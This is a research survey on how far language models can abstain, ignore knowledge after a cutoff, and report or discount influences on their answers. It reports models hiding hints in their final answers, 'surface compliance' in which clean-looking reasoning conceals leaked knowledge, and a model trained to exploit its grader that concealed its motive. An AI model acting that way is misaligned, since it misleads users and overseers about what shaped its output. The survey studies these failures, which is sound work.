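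Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

These models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Once a model has written that the dog's weight is missing, the trigger is no longer hidden. If it still answers, it has detected the problem but failed to act on it. However, some of the written doubt may be formulaic. The model s1 was trained to write "Wait" and criticize itself repeatedly, and counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions also produced more false alarms.

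Tülu 3 allows a more direct test of the incentive because versions from each stage of its post-training are published. Earlier stages mostly improved its abstention, except on questions with missing information. The last stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. In *MetaFaith*, however, the same stage slightly raised the best-prompt score of the 8-billion-parameter version, from 0.53 to 0.55. The two tests measure different behaviour, and a model may learn to soften its wording while declining fewer questions.

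### Three meanings of "unsure"

These studies also use "uncertainty" to mean different things. *MetaFaith* measures how much a model's answers vary. Miao and Ungar's probe estimates the chance that an answer is right, while Chen and colleagues compare familiar with unfamiliar material. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the spread of a model's predictions, its belief that a prediction is correct, and what it has learned. An instruction to flag when "unsure" could refer to any of these.

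| Request | Do answers vary? | Is an error likely? | Does the model lack knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a chemical element | Yes | No | No |
| Guess the next roll of a fair die | Possibly | Yes | No, nobody can know |
| Give the birthday of an obscure person | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a true-or-false question on an unknown subject | Possibly | Half the time | Yes |
| Give a date that all the training texts have wrong | No | Yes | Yes, but it has learned a false date |

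A user who asks for a warning usually wants one when an error is likely. But a model might flag a chemical element because many answers were possible, and leave a wrong date unflagged because only one date came up.

How much a model's answers vary also depends on how the variation is measured. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings with the same meaning, so probability can be spread across several tokens even when the model has only one answer. In one example from Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct could phrase its reply to an opinion question in many ways but always took the same position. In their other example, the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem, yet its activations resembled those of uncertain cases. A probe of the activations can therefore find signs of uncertainty even when the answers are consistent.

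Some errors leave no trace in the model's internal state. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training data. If every text about a minor battle copied the same wrong date from one encyclopedia, and nothing else in the data conflicted with it, training would produce the same weights as in a world where the texts were identical but the date was correct. The same question would also produce the same activations in both worlds. In the terms used earlier, P₁ and P₀ are identical, so no probe, prompt or training method that relies only on the model's internal state could flag the error without also flagging the same answer where it is true. A conflict with other facts, such as the commanding general having died a year before the stated date, could leave a trace. Otherwise, detecting the error requires a source outside the model.

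## Can a model ignore what it learned from one source or after one date?

A user who knows that an encyclopedia has the wrong date for a battle may tell a model to ignore that encyclopedia. If the user has pasted the article into the prompt under its title, the model can see which sentences to ignore. If the model was trained on the article, the article only changed its weights, which usually keep no record of where a belief came from.

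Even a visible label, such as a web page's publication date, helps only if it is correct. Some pages carry the wrong date, and others change after publication. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) asked three models to forecast events that took place after the models' training had ended, so knowledge of those events could not have come from the weights. The models had a search tool limited to pages from before a given date. Yet 16.7 to 18.5% of the claims behind the forecasts, weighted by their influence, relied on information that became public only after that date. Without the search tool, the share was below 1%.

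For information stored in a model's weights, the best evidence is about dates rather than sources. Dates are probably the easier case because many facts include their own date. A model that has learned that a president took office in January 2021 can infer that this happened after 2020, even with no record of when or where it learned the fact. But it can't infer which encyclopedia the fact came from unless training has attached sources to facts. A model's information about dates can also be imprecise. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a model that was asked which song topped the American charts on a particular day in July 2023. The model could identify which song had replaced which, but not exactly when.

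### Prompted knowledge cutoffs

A *prompted knowledge cutoff* is an instruction to answer as if nothing after a given date were known. Researchers use it in *backtesting*, which tests a forecaster on past events to avoid waiting for outcomes. In a trading test, for example, *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) instructs a model not to use "any knowledge about events after" the date of each trade. If the model remembers later share prices, the test measures its memory instead of its skill.

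Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such instructions on three kinds of question. The success rates are averages over DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, each tested with two versions of the instruction.

| What the question tests | Example | Cutoff | Expected answer | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct fact | Who is the US president? | 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
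| The meaning of a word | What does "deepfake" mean? | 2018 | No clear definition | 70.0% |
| An indirect effect of a later event | In which year will Tokyo hold the Olympics? | 2018 | 2020 | 19.2% |

The figure for word meanings is less impressive than it looks, because random changes in wording would pass the test about half the time. Gao and colleagues turned each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted the instruction as successful if it moved the answer at all towards the older meaning.

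All three sets also contain only questions where the cutoff should change the answer. They therefore measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate, and a model that gave outdated answers to everything would appear to follow the instruction perfectly.

### The Tokyo Olympics

Tokyo was due to host the Summer Olympics in 2020, but the organisers postponed them to 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A model with a prompted cutoff of 2018 should therefore give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Games. To do this, it has to recognise that the 2021 date depends on the pandemic, which came after the cutoff. It then has to infer the year someone in 2018 would have expected, either from the published schedule or from the four-year cycle.

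The question does not mention the pandemic. The model also cannot simply reject answers after the cutoff, since 2020 and 2021 are both after it. The question about the president is much easier because the model has learned when each president took office and can pick the one in office at the cutoff.

The Olympics question has a trigger about causes, in the terms used earlier. Its expected answer is well documented, and the Games kept the name Tokyo 2020. Other questions have a less obvious answer, such as one that asks how someone in 2021 would have predicted Nvidia's share price in 2023. The expected answer is "gradual growth", but investors in 2021 would have disagreed about that, so some of the failures may be due to the answer key.

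### Simulated and true ignorance

Multiple-choice answers can hide smaller leaks. A model might choose the expected answer while leaning towards the real one, and only its probabilities would show this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, therefore asked nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, for the probability of each event. They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*:

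Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A model is in *simulated ignorance* when its training data probably contained the outcome and the prompt tells it to disregard such knowledge. It is in *true ignorance* when the outcome came after its training data ended. Li and colleagues compared the two:

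Gap = average Brier score in true ignorance − average Brier score in simulated ignorance

If the instruction worked and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the gap would be zero.

The 477 questions (470 in one passage of the paper) came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes of 201 were known before all the models' training cutoffs, and those of the other 276 only after all the cutoffs. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than every outcome.

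The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed the most on business questions (91%) and the least on politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes the outcomes of events like elections harder to suppress.

The paper is inconsistent about the absolute size of the gap. Its results by type of model imply a remaining gap of about 0.07, but it gives 0.13 elsewhere. The larger figure looks like the gap without the instruction, since 0.07 is about half of it.

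### Were the later questions harder?

A gap could also appear if the later questions were simply harder to forecast. Li and colleagues tested this with questions whose outcomes became known in the last three months of 2024, before the training cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did better on questions that came after both cutoffs, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the better forecaster in general. Human forecasters on Metaculus also found the two full sets about equally hard, with early forecasts scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

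This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but DeepSeek-V3.2's training data may have covered the months before each outcome without including the outcome itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this advantage *recency*. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on a score based on the Brier score. The largest difference is nearly as large as the 0.068 between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores from before and after a cutoff cannot separate memory from recency without an outside reference, such as a comparable model that had not seen the outcomes.

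A jump in error exactly at a model's cutoff would be better evidence of memory, because background knowledge should become outdated gradually. Li and colleagues report jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, each at the model's own cutoff. But they averaged scores over three-month periods, which can make a gradual change look like a jump. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump in four leading models when they used models from other companies as controls. They did find a jump of 0.078 when they compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts by earlier models from the same family.

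Which explanation is right matters less for judging whether the model obeyed. The instruction ruled out everything after 1 January 2023, so a model that relied on news from autumn 2024 disobeyed, whether or not it knew the outcome.

### Clean reasoning with leaked knowledge

Li and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning and had GPT-4o check it for references to anything after the cutoff. GPT-4o found none in 98.8% of the texts from models trained to reason and 98.2% of those from the others. Human checkers agreed with 94% of its judgments on a sample of 36. Yet the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. This is *surface compliance*, in which the output appears to follow the instruction but the forbidden information still shapes the answer.

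In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that history suggested a starting point of about 10 to 20%, then settled on 4%. There was no ceasefire. The model's knowledge of the outcome may have influenced its forecast, but a careful forecaster in early 2023 could also have arrived at 4%. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by averaging over many questions.

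A formula from Zhang and Stadie shows how small the influence on each forecast can be. Suppose that leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the real outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − w times its original size, so the Brier score improves by

honest Brier score × w × (2 − w)

Moving a forecast halfway to the outcome gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the outcome. If the score is 0.24 without the leak and improves to 0.17 with it, roughly as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the forecast moves only about 16% of the way (w ≈ 0.16). For an event that did happen, the model would forecast 50% instead of 40%, and its reasoning need not look strange. This assumes the same shift on every question, whereas a real model probably remembers some outcomes well and others not at all.

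Measures based on stated claims can therefore miss much of the leakage. When Zhang and colleagues gave models only an instruction about the date, the influence-weighted share of claims that relied on later information was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was 26.0% for Qwen3.5-35B in a harder test, where the model had to rank stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, a period that included the start of the pandemic.

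Telling the model to review its own answer lowered this share to 10.3%. Its ranking score also fell, from 0.704 to 0.602 (a random order would average 0.5), so some of its apparent skill had come from knowledge from after the cutoff. The review may have helped because a model can check a claim it has written against the cutoff, which makes the trigger partly visible. It can't check knowledge that influenced the ranking without appearing in the text.

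Training can have the same weakness. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rewarded two Qwen models for listing evidence with no claims from after the cutoff, which reduced the share of such claims to between 0.6 and 3.7%. The reward depended on what the models listed, so they could have earned it by leaving later knowledge off the list while still using it. After training, they ranked pandemic-era stocks better than they had ranked stocks whose returns they could not have seen. *TEMPO* treats this as evidence of real skill, but unlisted use of later knowledge would produce the same result.

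### Restating the cutoff

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for better instructions. One was for the model to restate its cutoff in a short sentence before answering. Another was to recall relevant facts together with their years. The table shows how often each model then chose the expected answer to questions about indirect effects.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
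|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With the cutoff restated | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With the cutoff restated, then dated facts recalled | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

A sentence such as "my knowledge ends in 2004" contains nothing about the question, so the model can't use it to identify which of its beliefs came later. The sentence might help the model use dates it already knows, or it might just make the model more willing to abandon the real outcome. The results suggest some of both. When GPT-4o restated the cutoff, it chose the expected answer more often, but it also avoided the real outcome and still chose a wrong answer on 12.6% of questions, up from 6.2%. When it also recalled dated facts, this share fell to 7.6%.

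A model may restate the rule without following it. One model, asked to define "flash mob" with a cutoff of 2003, wrote, "My knowledge is limited to information available before 2003." It then gave the modern definition, including social media.

Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century. For each event, the model had to answer whether an event with that name ever occurred, given a cutoff zero to nine years before it. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to restate the cutoff and recall dated facts raised its average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "No", so a model could have scored 100% by ignoring the dates and giving that answer every time. Adding cutoffs shortly after each event would show whether the prompts make a model more selective.

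### Why GPT-4o's results differ

Given the same instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the indirect questions in the earlier study, by Gao and colleagues, and 50.5% in the later one, by Asai and colleagues. On direct facts, it did better in the earlier study, with 85.5% compared with 64.7%. The two studies used the same collection of questions but selected and scored them differently.

Gao and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three other models knew the real answer, and they counted a success whenever the instruction changed the answer. If GPT-4o had never learned that the Africa Cup of Nations moved from Morocco to Equatorial Guinea in 2015, it would answer "Morocco" with or without the cutoff, and this would count as a failure. Asai and colleagues removed such cases by keeping only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

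This filter probably explains only part of the difference. A success rate of 14.4% on 689 questions is about 99 successes. Even if the filter kept all of them, the success rate would reach 50.5% only if it kept no more than 196 questions in total.

The format also changed. Gao and colleagues offered two answers, the real one and the expected one, while Asai and colleagues offered four. Four options give a model more alternatives to the real outcome, which GPT-4o abandoned on 56.7% of questions. But the 50.5% counts only the expected answer, which a random guess would pick less often among four options than among two. The new format may have changed the model's behaviour in some other way, but it did not make success by chance more likely.

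The filter may have made the test of direct facts harder, because a fact that every model knows is likely to be famous, and famous facts may be harder for a model to ignore. Neither study tested these explanations, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

### Does reasoning help?

The three studies' results seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, two models trained to reason before answering did far better on indirect effects. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72% of questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53%, compared with 13 to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. But Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models, and step-by-step prompts halved GPT-4o's success in the table above.

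The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A model that reasons can work out that the Olympics follow a four-year cycle and answer 2020, which counts as a full success even if it can still recall that the Games were held in 2021. A Brier score also reflects small shifts in probability towards the real outcome. The same model could therefore be better at working out the expected answer and still leak knowledge into its forecasts.

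The larger gaps are also weak evidence that reasoning causes leakage. Li and colleagues compared three reasoning models with six others, and the two groups may differ in how many outcomes they have memorized. The researchers also put OpenAI's gpt-oss models in the non-reasoning group, although OpenAI released them as reasoning models. When the researchers asked the same models to write out their reasoning, the gap grew only from 0.086 to 0.097 in the reasoning group and from 0.064 to 0.067 in the non-reasoning group.

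The harm from step-by-step prompts seems to depend on what the model writes down. One question, with a cutoff of 2005, asked when YouTube launched its Partner Program. A model wrote that the programme began in 2007 and gave that as its answer, without comparing the date with the cutoff, although both were in the text. Another question, with a cutoff of 2021, asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. This time the model wrote that the country's parliament had voted for it in June 2021, then wrote that it had no information about events after December 2020, and answered "No". The benchmark counts this as correct, although the model had just described the vote.

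Reasoning can therefore help when the model works out a date and checks it against the cutoff, but hurt when the model produces the real outcome and repeats it. This would explain why step-by-step prompts raised Llama 3.3 70B's success from 72.0% to 82.2% on the historical events, where each question names the event whose date the model must work out. It would also explain why the prompts made little difference to gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering anyway. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly.

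### Forgetting items listed in the prompt

Another approach is to put the material to be forgotten in the prompt, which makes the trigger visible to the model. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (*In-Context Unlearning*, 2023) fine-tuned small open models on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. To make a model behave as if it had never trained on a particular review, they put that review at the start of the prompt with the wrong label, followed by a few other examples with correct labels. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence on the review towards what it would have been if the model had not trained on that review.

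Pawelczyk and colleagues measured success by how well an outside test could still tell that the model had trained on an item. They tried the method on a question-answering task with ten items to be forgotten, using a test that wrongly flagged 1% of other items. The test detected only 2.5% of the items to be forgotten even before the change, and 1.4% after it. Accuracy on other questions fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. The method also needs a copy of every item in the prompt, so a user who wants a model to ignore an encyclopedia would have to include all of its articles. The researchers acknowledge that long lists are impractical.

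*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could reply "forgot" to questions about a named topic, such as Paris, and answer other questions normally. With only a plain instruction, the models scored 0% on both tasks, which suggests that they didn't answer in the required form. With five examples added to the prompt, Llama 2 7B said "forgot" in 90% of the cases where it should, but it answered only 25% of the other questions correctly. Most of the change was a general increase in "forgot" replies, regardless of topic.

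Fine-tuning made the model more selective, with scores of 85% and 80%. Takashiro and colleagues then converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. When the model was told to forget Paris and asked about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" still appeared in the middle layers, and "forgot" replaced it only in the last one. The training had changed what the model wrote without removing the answer from its computation.

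### Hindsight in people

People also find it hard to set aside what they know. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes, including a war between British and Gurkha forces, and told some of them how each had ended. He asked those who had been told to judge the possible outcomes as if they didn't know the ending. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who hadn't heard it did, an effect now called *hindsight bias*. Experiments with mock jurors have found that evidence can influence a verdict even after a judge has told the jury to disregard it.

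These people knew exactly which fact to ignore, so a hidden trigger can't explain their failure. They could not work out what they would have thought without that fact, and a model may have the same difficulty. A model trained only on text from before the cutoff, like those in *DatedGPT* (2026), has no later knowledge to ignore.

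## Can a model report or discount what influenced its answer?

Some honesty instructions put a model in the same position as the people in the hindsight experiments. To follow "say if you used the hint", it has to report an influence on its answer, and to follow "do not let the applicant's name affect your judgement", it has to remove one. Both would require it to work out what it would have answered without the influence.

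Influence is also harder to report when a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model would offer an applicant an interview 60% of the time under name A and 50% of the time under name B. If name A never hurts the applicant, it makes the difference in 10 of every 60 interviews offered under that name. A model that processed only the name A version could find the 60% figure if it had perfect access to its own activity, but it would have to estimate the 50% from general knowledge of its tendencies.

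### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can run both versions, as in the hint experiments mentioned earlier, which often use multiple-choice questions. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites Turpin et al. (2023) and Yanda Chen et al. (2025) as evidence that written reasoning can leave out such an influence.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the "thinking" of 12 open reasoning models with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer.

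| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking and the answer | About 32% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Models acknowledged the hint in their thinking in about 88% of cases, but in their answers in only about 33%. The gap was much wider for some models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers, though these figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts. Models from every family also acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

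A model's thinking is part of its context when it writes its answer, so a failure to notice the hint can't explain most of these omissions. But a model can notice a hint without detecting its influence. For example, it might write that the user suggests B, work through the problem, arrive at B and treat the suggestion as irrelevant.

The percentages are also only hit rates. A test of "say if you used the hint" would need the false-alarm rate from cases where the hint made no difference. A user who only wants to know about hints could instead write "mention any hint in the question", since its trigger is visible in the text.

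In the 11.8% of cases with no acknowledgement anywhere, the models may not have detected any influence. *Thought Branches* describes several ways a hint could work, such as causing one plainly illogical step or adding a slight bias that builds up over the whole text. Researchers can distinguish these by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the answers shift. If the shift is gradual, there may be no particular step for the model to report.

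*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning that told them to leave out something they would normally include, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. In one version the reason was hatred of humans, and in another it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The inserted text changed the outputs, but the models did not disclose this, even though they could read both the instruction and the reason.

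### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Other influences never appear in any text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, computes 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the network with features that people can interpret more easily, and mapped which features affected which others.

The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The features behind the answer were the same in this longer conversation.

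Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its internal computations. The model probably could not report its method, since it had no obvious reason to conceal it. It might also have interpreted the question as a request for a method that a person could follow. The tracing also gives the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

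In another example, the model had to compute five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do unaided, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model's value for the cosine away from 0.8. The hint's influence could therefore be traced from outside the model, but the experiment did not test whether the model could report it.

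### When people misreport causes

People also give explanations that don't match the causes of their behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

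Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach both at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically realised within 45 seconds that they could tie a weight to a cord and use it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless cue, a weight twirled on a cord, and all of them credited that cue instead.

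Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer such causes from what seems plausible instead of observing them directly, and that people are right when the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to notice. In one test, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no measurable effect on the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had made the passage more moving. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect. Claude's account of addition fits this explanation, since anyone who had been to school could have given it without seeing inside the model.

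Another of their experiments compared reported influences with real ones. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to give certain related words later, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the estimated number who were influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244% depending on the word, so for some words far more people reported an influence than had experienced one.

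Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport causes in general. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was cited very often but no research programme had continued its experiments.

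### Bias in hiring decisions

The instruction "Do not let race influence your decision" requires a model to discount an influence, not just report it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

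In a simple setting, the instructions seemed to work. Racial differences in interview rates were less than about 2 percentage points for the four open models. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the difference for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the bias, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

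The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote out its reasoning, and found 63 résumés where changing the name changed its decision. None of its reasoning acknowledged the applicant's race or gender.

Editing the activations worked better than the instructions. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations for each group on a separate set of invented scenarios, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction for race and another for gender. They then moved every applicant's activations to the midpoint along each direction. For example, if two groups average 2 and 6 along a direction, the edit sets everyone to 4.

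The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also reduced a bias that arose when a résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit removes much of the difference between the groups before the model decides, so the model does not have to detect any influence. Karvonen and Marks could use it only on the open models because it requires access to a model's activations.

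Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the search to factors that nobody had suspected. A language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application. The researchers then looked for factors that changed the decisions of seven models but rarely appeared in the models' stated reasons. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of loan applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

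Some decisions may flip by chance, so the 12.4% doesn't mean that the model failed to report an influence in all the other cases. Suppose that, out of 2,500 applications, the model approves 200 only in the minority-religion version and 108 only in the other, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. If religion never counts against minority applicants and chance flips are equally common in both directions, about 216 of the 308 flips happened by chance, and leaving religion out of those explanations would be correct. But Arcuschin and colleagues counted a statement that religion was "not a factor" as citing it, so some of the 12.4% may have been false denials.

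### What a correction requires

In a 1994 article on what they called "mental contamination", Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to correct an unwanted influence, people must be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgement to adjust it. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* similarly holds that people can regulate their biases only if they have motivation, awareness and skill.

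An instruction not to be influenced by race names the source of the bias and gives the model a reason to correct for it, but doesn't show how far the model's judgement has already moved, or in which direction. Without this information, the model can easily correct by the wrong amount. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, Wilson and Brekke review studies in which researchers warned people about a possible bias. The warnings sometimes removed the bias, but in other studies people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

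*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* gives an example of overcorrection. In an experiment, 83 students did a task that brought certain character traits to mind, then judged a person whose behaviour was ambiguous. Their judgements shifted towards those traits. When the researchers reminded students of the task, the judgements shifted the other way.

Overcorrection might also explain why the hiring models favoured Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks considered the related possibility that phrases about diversity in one company's description had caused the bias, but it persisted after they removed the phrases. Every condition in their main results included an instruction against bias, so those results can't show whether the models overcorrected or what they would have done without the instruction.

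The order in which a model reads two answers is a simpler case, because it should not affect which one the model judges better. Developers often use language models to make such judgments. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave three early models pairs of similar answers to 80 questions and asked for a verdict on each pair in both orders. Their prompt told the judge not to let the order influence its decision.

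| Judge | Consistent verdict | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The instruction left a large bias in place, though the answers in each pair were hard to tell apart and these figures alone don't show whether the instruction helped. Part of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first answer came from a preference for the name "Assistant A". After Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second position more often than the first. If the model had tried to correct only for order, it would have targeted the wrong influence.

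Zheng and colleagues dealt with order bias by asking for each verdict twice, once in each order, and declaring a tie unless the same answer won both times. This doubles the number of verdicts needed, but it lets the researchers make a comparison that the judge cannot make when it sees only one order. More recently, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) put order bias at 5 to 15% and recommended randomising the order, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) noted that models trained specifically as judges have such biases too.

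### Failing to detect and failing to disclose

A model that doesn't mention an influence may be unable to detect it, or may detect it and leave it out. Both produce the same answer, but they call for different remedies. A better instruction might get the model to disclose an influence it has detected, but not one it can't detect. Three tests can help distinguish the two cases.

| Test | If the model cannot detect the influence | If it detects the influence but leaves it out |
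|---|---|---|
| Probe its activations | The probe may or may not find a trace | The probe should find a trace |
| Reward disclosure | Admissions stay the same, or rise equally with and without an influence | Admissions rise mainly where there was an influence |
| Train it briefly on correct reports | Little improvement on new kinds of influence | Clear improvement on new kinds of influence |

The hiring study is a good case for these tests because its results fit both explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet did not mention race or gender even in its thinking, where other models usually acknowledge hints. That suggests it may not have detected the influence. But companies train models to avoid discrimination, which could discourage a model from naming race as a reason anywhere in its output.

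To apply the tests, researchers would run each résumé many times under different names and separate the résumés where the name changes the interview rate from those where it doesn't. A probe would then have to tell these two groups apart. Karvonen and Marks's edit shows that the open models' activations contain information about an applicant's race and that this information affects decisions. It doesn't show that the activations also contain information about whether race influenced a particular decision.

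Even a successful probe might only be detecting borderline applicants, because a small bias changes the decision mainly for those close to the cutoff. Researchers could check this by including equally borderline applicants in a setting where the model shows no bias. A model's own reports could also rely on closeness to the cutoff. If the model knew that it tended to favour certain names, it could report a possible influence on every close decision without perceiving that influence in any particular case.

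For the incentive test, the researchers would change the consequences of an admission. Every prompt in the hiring study forbade bias, so a model that cited race would have been admitting to breaking an instruction. A new prompt could say that race may have affected the decision, that an accurate admission will lead to a second review, and that a false one will waste the reviewer's time. If admissions rose equally for both groups of résumés, the prompt would only have made the model more likely to confess.

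Penalties for disclosure can affect whether a model reports what influenced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. For instance, it ended poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, because it had learned that this raised its score. Training had also penalised it for mentioning these flaws, and it did not reveal its motive when asked. Yet a feature that represented the flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, and suppressing such features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

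The training test could train a model on correct reports about other influences, such as an applicant's Spanish, and then ask it whether names affected its answer. If a few examples were enough, the model probably already had a usable signal. Success after long training would be harder to interpret, because training can create an ability to report the influence that the model didn't have before. The copy that Ferrara trained to detect changes in its own computation made no errors, but that doesn't mean the original model had been detecting those changes without reporting them. The same uncertainty applies to training models to admit their faults.

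## How can a model be trained to state its uncertainty?

Errors are easier to label than hidden influences because a researcher can ask a model questions with known answers and record which ones it gets right, without asking the model anything about itself. Most methods for training a model to state its uncertainty use this kind of record. They calculate how often the model is right, attach a matching statement of confidence to its answers, and train it to produce that statement. This provides labels specific to the model, which ordinary instruction tuning lacks.

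### Supervised training on stated confidence

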